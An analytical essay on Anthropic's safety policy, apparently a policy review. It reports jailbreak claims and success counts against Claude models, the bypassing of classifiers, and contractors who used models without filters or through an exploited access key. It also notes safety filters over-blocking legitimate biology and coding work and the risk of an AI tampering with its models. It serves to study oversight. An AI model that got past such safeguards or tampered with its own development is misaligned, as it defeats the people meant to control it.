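Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it using only prompts. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Such claims are hard for the public to judge, partly because Fable 5 routes restricted questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. A tester could get an answer on a sensitive subject without reaching the stronger model, and only an expert could tell whether the answer was useful.

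Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 0DIN, an AI security vendor, had tried its collection of known jailbreaks on three Claude models. Of these, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall called the 11 a minimum because the US government's order in June cut the testing short. At about the same time, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true, since a jailbreak that works on some forbidden requests may not get past the biological filters. 0DIN's counts are better evidence of progress between models than of how dangerous Fable 5 was.

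The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the importance of the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. The Decoder notes that the filter Anthropic trained to block it also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

An earlier dispute was about whether the safeguards were meant to cover chemical weapons. Someone publicly claimed to have got instructions for a chemical weapon out of a Claude model. In an online discussion, another person replied that this was little evidence either way, because Anthropic had explicitly left chemical weapons out of its first ASL-3 protections. But the policy's threshold included them, and Anthropic had relied heavily on the public challenge, which used questions about chemical weapons, as evidence that its classifiers worked. By the reply's reasoning, success in that challenge would also be little evidence that the biological safeguards worked.

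### What a successful break proves

Even when people got past the prototype safeguards, they usually received worse answers than an unguarded model would have given. Across the eight questions in the public challenge, answers from successful jailbreaks scored on average about 69% as high as the unguarded model's for relevant detail. Testers moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, which probably explains part of the gap. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4.

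The safeguards still stop everyone who doesn't have a working jailbreak. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since ASL-3 launched, which was better than it had forecast. It is less able to rule out secret ones. In 2025 it planned to look for jailbreaks in actual use with slower, more powerful monitoring, but later made this a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on.

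The evidence better supports the claim that the safeguards make misuse harder. Fifty hours is a small part of a weapons project that takes months, so the delay alone wouldn't stop a determined group. The skill required is probably a bigger obstacle, since few people who want to build a weapon are also expert at breaking AI safeguards. But if someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without that skill until Anthropic fixes it.

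Fast repairs are therefore essential. In a 2025 test, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and the company expected that it could often fix weaknesses in the live system within ten days. In February 2026 it admitted that repairs had taken longer than it had hoped, though by then it had fixed every jailbreak it knew of except the most recent.

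Stronger filters also hinder legitimate users. In the same 2025 test, retraining raised the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked in one advanced biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

Whether the safeguards fell short of Anthropic's own standard depends on which version applies. The known jailbreaks don't clearly violate the milder reading of 2025 or the promise in version 3.4. The slow repairs are harder to reconcile with version 2.2, which required Anthropic to fix breaches promptly enough that they didn't meaningfully help an attacker. Without knowing the repair times, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic met that requirement.

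### The contractors without filters

The case that a breach occurred is much stronger for the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The Next Web reported that contractors had 133 million conversations there without the biological filters. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The company admitted that its February report hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk, and raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

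In 2025 Anthropic had written that a period with its answer filters down would be similar to one with a universal jailbreak available, but worse. It expected such periods to be rare, but the filters were down for these contractors for 11 months.

Anthropic disclosed the gap in mid-August 2026, so it must have begun by mid-September 2025. Version 2.2 was in force for at least the first five months of the gap. That version allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users only if Anthropic could demonstrate that other controls gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic is very unlikely to have demonstrated this for platforms it hadn't considered.

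Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger, but trusting them wasn't a sufficient safeguard. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw on the same platforms to get an access key and used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for work they hadn't been assigned. They could get in this way for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026.

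Participants in a bounty programme would not have found the missing filters, because such programmes ask people to attack filters that are switched on. Anthropic regularly checked that its filters blocked the same prompts on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but these checks evidently missed the gap. An outside evaluator with a list of every place the models run could have found the gap by sending the same forbidden question to each.

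## Is the charge of safety-washing justified?

Safety-washing means presenting a product or company as safer than its conduct warrants. Critics of the RSP use the term for three complaints: that the policy makes Anthropic look safer than it is, that voluntary policies delay binding law, and that a respected policy makes a dangerous AI race look responsible.

The complaint about appearances is partly justified for the period when the pause commitment stood, and less so since Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic's record on legislation mostly contradicts the claim about delay. Nobody has good evidence for or against the claim about the race, which may matter most. Other critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, accuse Anthropic of the opposite, exaggerating danger to get regulation that suits it.

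### Judging a company by what it gives up

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can often see what it has given up. In a 2023 brief on how policymakers can judge intentions in AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended looking at costly signals. A statement is more believable if the speaker loses something by making it or by going back on it. One of the brief's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable one.

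Giving up revenue is weak evidence of sincerity if the company gains more from looking good. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract. If this was the two-year, $200 million agreement described in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), the loss was only about 1% of the company's annual revenue at its late-2025 pace. A cynical company might accept that loss for the publicity, but it would be much less likely to risk being designated a supply-chain threat, as Anthropic later was. However, the dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the RSP doesn't cover, so the refusal is better evidence about the company than about the policy.

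Harm that the policy itself does to Anthropic is better evidence against the charge. Anthropic's weapons filters block some legitimate biologists and programmers, who can switch to a competitor. The company has also published findings that hurt it, including that some contractors used Claude without those filters over an 11-month period.

### Does the policy make Anthropic look safer than it is?

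Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks the charge is justified. After the February 2026 rewrite, she said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She called the rewrite a strategic announcement that the company was "open for business". She also thought the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harm from today's chatbots, such as ordinary errors.

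Her complaint about scope is accurate, although Anthropic has always described the RSP as a policy on catastrophic risk. Her explanation of the rewrite is less well supported. If Anthropic had decided that safety no longer helped its business, it would probably have talked about safety less, but it published long Risk Reports, called for the industry to slow down and paused some of its own work.

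A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index made a related criticism of the industry as a whole, saying that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. The same index reported a gap between reassuring public messages and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and did not name Anthropic. The reviewer's criticism still partly applies to Anthropic, which can fairly claim to be more open than its rivals but received the same D+ as OpenAI from the panel for its plans to control very advanced AI.

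The best evidence for the charge is the pause commitment, because Anthropic benefited from it and later withdrew it. When Anthropic repeated the commitment in May 2025, its staff had already been discussing something like version 3.0 of the policy for about four months, so readers thought the commitment was firmer than many people inside the company did.

How much Anthropic gained from that impression is less certain:

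- **Recruitment.** Drake Thomas of Anthropic accepted that the RSP had played some role here. In the discussion of the rewrite, a critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such claims, but was surprised at how few specific cases he had seen.
- **Influence with legislators.** While the promise stood, Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and, by Amodei's account, proposed an early version of its exemption for smaller companies. That shows access to the people writing the law. It doesn't show that the promise won Anthropic that access.
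- **Reputation with customers.** The promise seems to have mattered little here. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a report that Anthropic's annual revenue pace had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Most of that growth must have come after the company dropped the promise.

For at least 13 months, Anthropic appeared more constrained than it was, and some people probably joined partly for that reason. The effect was safety-washing, even if nobody intended it. The charge is harder to justify for the current policy, which openly states that Anthropic may go ahead when it can't meet the standard it recommends to others.

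### Do voluntary policies delay binding law?

Several critics feared in 2023 that governments would accept company policies in place of legislation. Oliver Habryka has since described a less obvious way this could happen. He estimated that about 60% of AI safety talent and funding had gone into plans built on testing models and getting companies to make conditional commitments, effort that he and others had wanted to spend persuading governments to slow AI down. Someone who works on such research replied that this overstated the shift, and a METR employee said the organization had hired only two or three people from full-time technical safety jobs.

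Habryka's figure is a guess, but his argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having lobbied against regulation. RSPs could have delayed regulation by occupying the people most likely to campaign for it.

Anthropic's lobbying mostly counts against the charge. In 2025 the company opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that it had called the ban "too blunt". The Senate then removed the ban from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic later supported SB 53.

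In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) went further with its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for legislators. Large developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months and certify each year that they were following their own safety framework. Fines would rise with global revenue and repeated violations. The company also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures.

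The proposal would hold Anthropic to stricter rules than the RSP does in two ways. It covers offensive cyber operations, for which the RSP has no threshold, and it would require regular independent evaluation, while the RSP requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. A company trying to use its voluntary policy to prevent legislation would have little reason to propose either.

The proposal is much less definite about stopping a dangerous model. Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter one, but offers legislators a range of options. Under one of them, the government agency could act only on a risk assessment by the developer or an independent evaluator, not on its own. Developers would also still write their own frameworks. If legislators adopted only the easiest parts, the result would be close to today's voluntary system with fines added.

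Karnofsky's account of how company policies influence law makes the withdrawn promise more important. He thinks governments can much more easily require something that companies already do than something none of them does. He considers the requirement to have a policy like the RSP a substantial part of the most promising regulation so far. By the same reasoning, Anthropic made a compulsory pause harder to legislate when it withdrew its promise to pause voluntarily. Karnofsky would reply that no company was going to pause because of such a policy anyway, so withdrawing the promise only deprived legislators of a misleading example.

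Evan Hubinger defended RSPs in 2023 as a route to regulation, but now thinks it extremely unlikely that they will lead to it. This is evidence that the plan failed, but not that the policies caused the failure, since political support for strict rules was already weak.

### Does a respected policy legitimise the race?

Several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were hurrying to build AI that improves itself, and that people might permanently lose control of it. Axios raised a milder form of the objection in 2025, asking whether it was hypocritical for Anthropic to express "appropriate fear" of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

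The RSP would be harmful only if it persuaded people to join, fund or tolerate a race they would otherwise have opposed. Hypocrisy alone wouldn't be enough. Habryka's recollections suggest that the policy sometimes played this persuasive role. He had complained to Anthropic employees that the company was pushing AI capabilities forward, which he thought it had promised not to do. They told him that any such promise was vague, whereas the RSP was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. They were using the policy to answer someone who objected to the race. This is one critic's memory, but it fits what Thomas said about recruitment.

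However, companies don't seem to need a respected safety policy to compete in the AI race. Meta and xAI are competing with frameworks that the institute's panel graded C- and D. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, which is enough to explain most investors' interest. The RSP is more likely to have affected which company safety-minded people worked for than whether the race took place. That could still matter, because those people might otherwise have become the race's best-informed opponents or joined a less careful company.

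A company's calls for restraint are weak evidence that its worries are sincere if it can make them without slowing down. The institute points out that in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Anthropic's pause in November is better evidence, because the company acted alone and while preparing to sell shares.

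### The opposite charge: exaggerated danger

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks said Anthropic was responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

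In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. Neowin reported his remarks in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, and by August it was restricting work on its own Astra model because of the model's possible cyber abilities.

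The accusation has two parts, and the evidence differs for each. On regulation, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and the Advanced AI Framework has similar limits. Most start-ups would therefore face no direct burden.

Compliance costs might burden a medium-sized challenger more than a large company. If compliance cost $20 million a year, an invented figure, it would take 4% of revenue at a company just above the $500 million threshold and about 0.03% at one earning $65 billion. Kahn, who supports regulation, concedes that large companies usually find it easier to comply, but compares the industry to restaurants, where food safety rules coexist with plenty of competition. Sacks also worries about open models. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room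 for them, but a power to restrict models after release would be hard to apply to weights that thousands of people have already copied.

Outsiders have sometimes been more worried than Anthropic about the danger of its models. METR thought the company might have crossed its automated-research threshold almost four months before Anthropic said so. When the government suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak, Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same things. A company that consistently exaggerated danger would have behaved differently in both cases. But a company could still overstate distant risks while playing down those of a product it wants to sell, so the accusations of exaggeration and safety-washing don't necessarily cancel each other out.

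Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of covering corporate spin and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". This is a journalist's impression, and even if he is right, it doesn't settle whether the charge is justified, because sincere people can support rules that happen to help their company.

### How a policy can be marketing and still work

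Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without a policy much like the RSP. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. Keeping the classifiers running required help from many teams with other work to do, and the policy gave those teams a shared goal. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. Karnofsky isn't a neutral witness, but he admits that he isn't sure the work on jailbreaks deserved so much effort.

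He expected the policy to work because Anthropic would try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly associated with safety, not because the policy would bind the company absolutely. Such a policy changes behaviour because it affects the company's reputation, so Anthropic's use of the RSP as marketing doesn't show that the RSP is empty. The policy fails when the company can keep its reputation for safety without meeting the standard, either because outsiders can't check or because the company can change the standard without much embarrassment.

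### What would settle the argument?

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy makes Anthropic look safer than it is | Evaluators with inside access regularly find the private evidence worse than the public reports | They find no such pattern over several reports, including the sections on biology |
| Voluntary policies delay law | Legislators or Anthropic's lobbyists cite the RSP as a reason to drop or weaken a bill | Legislators use the policies as a minimum and add stricter duties, with Anthropic's support |
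| The policy legitimises the race | Employees, investors or officials say they would have opposed the company without it | They say they would have made the same choice anyway |
| Anthropic exaggerates danger to shape regulation | Outside testers repeatedly find its models less dangerous than it claimed, and it backs rules that mainly burden smaller rivals | Testers find at least as much danger, and it backs rules that cost it more than its rivals |

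METR's embedded staff may soon be able to test the claim about appearances. Testing the claims about law and exaggerated danger requires a bill that would hurt Anthropic, such as one letting an agency block its next model. If Anthropic supported that bill when the model was ready to sell, both claims would be much harder to believe.

The claim about the race is the hardest to test. An independent researcher could ask people who joined Anthropic between September 2023 and February 2026 what they thought the company had promised, and whether they would have joined without that promise. But many of them now own shares in the company, which might bias their answers, and asking them on the day they joined would have been better.

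## Which criticisms has Anthropic acted on, and which has it rejected?

Anthropic has acted mostly on requests to explain itself more clearly or to let others check its work. It has not restored the pause commitment or quantified most of its thresholds, the first two changes that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended in July 2026. It slowed some of its work that autumn but has not written those decisions into the policy.

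### How Anthropic replies, and which replies bind it

Anthropic has a new rule to follow only when the policy's text changes, and that rule stays in force until the board approves a different one. The company lists each revision in a changelog and sometimes gives its reasons.

If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, its current policy also requires it to keep its practice in line with the description or to report noteworthy changes. It has no such duty for company blog posts or remarks to journalists, such as the spokesperson's comment to Garrison Lovely in 2025 that the original policy was "outdated".

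Employees often answer objections in more detail than the company does. Holden Karnofsky and Drake Thomas both did so after the 2026 rewrite, but spoke only for themselves. The distinction matters because some critics had relied on employees' informal assurances about the old pause commitment.

Dario Amodei's essays are harder to classify. As chief executive, he can order the steps he describes, but in his November 2026 essay he called them steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it could reverse them without changing the policy.

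Anthropic also answered the company survey for FLI's Summer 2026 index. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, and nine cover safety practices, frameworks and teams. The answers describe to reviewers what Anthropic does but don't oblige it to continue. FLI made its recommendations later, so the answers can't be a reply to them.

### The ledger

A change that follows a complaint may already have been planned, so each entry in the fourth column ends with a judgement on whether criticism caused the change. "Acknowledged" means Anthropic has said it did, "plausible" means the timing and content fit, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to tell.

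| Criticism | Who made it, and when | Anthropic's response | Resulting change | Status in v3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement agreements could silence staff | Oliver Habryka, mid-2024 | A co-founder admitted the practice and said the company was already ending it | Rule protecting people who raise safety concerns. Plausible | In force |
| Too little independent scrutiny | Paul Christiano, 2023; IAPS, 2024 | No reason given in the changelog | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request reviews (v3.2). Plausible | In force, but few reviews are compulsory |
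| Unclear whether Anthropic might still pause | Readers of v3.0, early 2026 | Agreed that the wording could be clearer | Statement that it may pause (v3.1). Acknowledged | In force |
| Redactions could go undisclosed | No critic named by Anthropic | Said its previous report already disclosed them | Duty to disclose each redaction (v3.4). Unknown | In force |
| Thresholds need numbers | Siméon Campos, 2023; FLI, July 2026 | Testing is too immature | More specific wording for novel weapons (v3.3). Unknown | Mostly in words |
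| Restore the pause commitment | FLI, July 2026 | Amodei rejected pausing AI development | Some work paused or delayed, but no new rule. Unknown | Absent |
| Take prevention as seriously as detection | FLI, July 2026 | No direct reply known | More staff on alignment and security. Unknown | No such requirement |
| Strengthen safeguards on military use | FLI, July 2026 | Amodei had earlier defended the company's limits | None known. Unknown | Outside the policy's scope |
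| Set minimum safety staffing, or require board approval for the most capable models | GovAI, early 2026 | No direct reply known | Over 100 more staff moved to safety work. Unknown | No minimum; board approval only in some cases |
| Ban AI that improves itself | Protesters, November 2026 | Amodei supported a speed limit | A 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Plausible | Absent |

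### Where the policy changed

The clearest case of Anthropic responding to readers is version 3.1. On its updates page, Anthropic said readers of version 3.0 had "noted two areas" where the language could be clearer. One was whether the company could still pause when the policy didn't require it. The other was whether "doubling progress" meant progress in AI abilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the first meaning. In the current text, Anthropic also promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its other commitments don't cover, which goes slightly further than reminding readers that it is free to stop.

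The dispute over non-disparagement agreements began in mid-2024, when Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked employees to sign them and keep them secret. Co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that some severance agreements had contained such terms and that this conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic had recently begun removing the terms, so Habryka's post may have sped up a change already under way. Version 2.0 of the policy, published that October, included a rule on non-disparagement agreements.

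Under that rule, Anthropic can't use a non-disparagement clause to stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. It could still ask people not to criticise the company on other subjects, and the two sides might disagree about what counts as safety. The rule names employees, candidates and former employees but not contractors, even though two of Anthropic's most serious lapses of 2026 happened on platforms that contractors used. Meta's case shows why such rules matter. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company undermined the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

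Anthropic has also expanded the channels for reporting breaches of the RSP. In March 2026 it published an update to its internal reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could help an employee who has noticed a problem but isn't ready to accuse a colleague. Anthropic said part of the update was made to match version 3.0 and didn't credit any critic.

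Version 3.2 only partly met Christiano's old request for independent oversight of changes to the policy. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings and more say over reviews of Risk Reports, but the board still approves changes to the policy itself.

Embedded evaluators arrived in October 2026, a step well beyond anything in the policy. But thezvi argues that companies haven't fully kept their promise of employee-like access, because they also want to protect intellectual property.

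Version 3.4 improved disclosure to the public but reduced it inside the company. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, with a brief reason where possible. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were due to receive the full report. Now the company must show it to at least 200 people, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made this change because some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

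This is a sensible security measure, but it weakens a check on the company. Anthropic expects employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Fewer people can now do that, and the policy doesn't specify who chooses them.

### FLI's four recommendations since July

Version 3.4 came too soon after the index to reflect it, and Anthropic hasn't revised the policy since, so the policy's text can't show how the company responded to FLI's recommendations. Anthropic's reasons for rejecting the first two come mostly from other statements.

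Amodei wrote in November that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

That doesn't quite answer FLI, which had asked Anthropic to restore a promise to pause under certain conditions. A company could make such a promise and still oppose a general halt. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence, which is a conditional promise, but outsiders can't see what would change his mind. thezvi saw no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that AI could no longer be built safely, or why he would then stop. He also asked whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei would oppose even that, fear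 of authoritarian states is not his decisive objection.

The delay to Anthropic's next model is closer to what FLI wanted, because the company said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. That makes the start of training depend on safeguards, as the old policy did, but only for one model, and Anthropic itself judges whether its progress is sufficient.

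The request for numbers long predates FLI's recommendation. Campos criticised the lack of a stated risk limit in October 2023, and Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then without giving one. It has added a few figures, such as the requirement that AI researchers cost no more than five times as much as the humans they would replace. These make a threshold more specific, but FLI wanted thresholds tied to the amount of risk, which a cost ratio doesn't measure.

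FLI's third recommendation came from reviewers who doubted that finding a dangerous model is enough to make it safe. Some of Anthropic's recent work fits this recommendation. Mathur reports that the company is improving the data and environments it uses in training and checking, before it adopts major new algorithms, whether they are safe and can be monitored. Anthropic hasn't connected this work to FLI, and FLI will have to judge in its next index whether the work is substantial.

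Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its system and a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. FLI cites an interview in which Amodei was asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Those statements are hard to reconcile, since he can't be sure the use stayed within the rules if he doesn't know what it was. The RSP can't settle the matter because it covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic deals with other uses in separate policies.

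### What happened to the Roadmap goals?

The Frontier Safety Roadmap offers a different test. Anthropic chose these goals itself, so failing to meet them can't be put down to unreasonable critics. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes, and its October 2026 update gives this record:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | Spring 2026 | Met |
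| Report on how data retention affects safeguards | Spring 2026 | Met, but no follow-up goal |
| Finish the first phase of the security research | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Delayed, then mostly met |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 2026 | Met |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, the document describing how it should behave | Various | Partly met, then retired |
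| Investigate misuse automatically | 1 January 2027 | Unfinished |
| Keep and analyse central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Unfinished |
| Make broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Unfinished, with new goals added |

The delayed security research included a test of having Anthropic's researchers work on isolated networks, which are cut off from outside systems to make the model weights harder to steal. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months because it wanted the same people to work on more immediate security improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

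By October, Anthropic had built prototypes to measure how much productivity it would lose by working in isolated environments, but it had done little on the matching physical security. It described the goal as "broadly achieved", which is generous, because someone with physical access to an isolated computer can steal from it without using a network. Still, Anthropic disclosed the omission itself, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

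The second project was meant to show that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, so that nobody could secretly substitute or alter the model. Anthropic built a working prototype and found one harmless fault along the way. It also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it had come to think it could get enough assurance without strict proof.

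The constitution goal has the weakest record. Anthropic kept the document up to date and tested its models against it, but admitted doing less adversarial testing of its safety arguments than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Anthropic then retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals work best. Alignment, one of the Roadmap's four areas, now has no goal with a target date. Anthropic aims not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. It may have kept to that aim, since its explanation is partly about the goal's usefulness, but outsiders can't tell how much the unfinished work influenced the decision.

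The timing of the unfinished goals is more troubling. Anthropic had written that its systems might automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. Three weeks after the October update, it disclosed that it had met its research threshold. The automated investigations and the central records were both due in January. The records were meant to help the company notice a person or an AI system tampering with its models, a danger that grows as AI does more of the research.

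### Disclosure versus binding limits

Most of the requests that led to policy changes were for disclosure or better procedure. Anthropic clarified its right to pause, agreed to mark redactions and let the Trust ask for reviews. None of these changes stops it from training or releasing a model. It didn't adopt the proposals that could have, such as a unilateral pause, a numerical limit on risk or compulsory board approval for the most capable models.

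There are exceptions in both directions. The rule on non-disparagement agreements does bind Anthropic, though it restricts the company's contracts rather than its models. Anthropic has resisted disclosing some information, including the baseline for its research threshold.

Anthropic further complicated this pattern in late 2026 by accepting limits on its work that it hadn't accepted as rules. In the days before its stock-market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco offices on the day of the debut. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents Amodei's proposed waiting period as an attempt to address some of these concerns. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, so the protest probably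 wasn't the main cause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after his announcement, which suggests that investors didn't see a delay of this length as a serious loss. They might react differently to a promise to stop for as long as necessary.

Anthropic's position is fairly consistent if it objects mainly to binding itself while its rivals remain free. Mathur reports that the law Amodei proposed in November would let regulators block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. This limit is stronger than the one Anthropic removed from its own policy. But critics who want such a limit will have to wait for legislators, unless Anthropic formalises its recent steps first. The 14-day wait would be an easy step to formalise first, since Anthropic has already said it will follow it.
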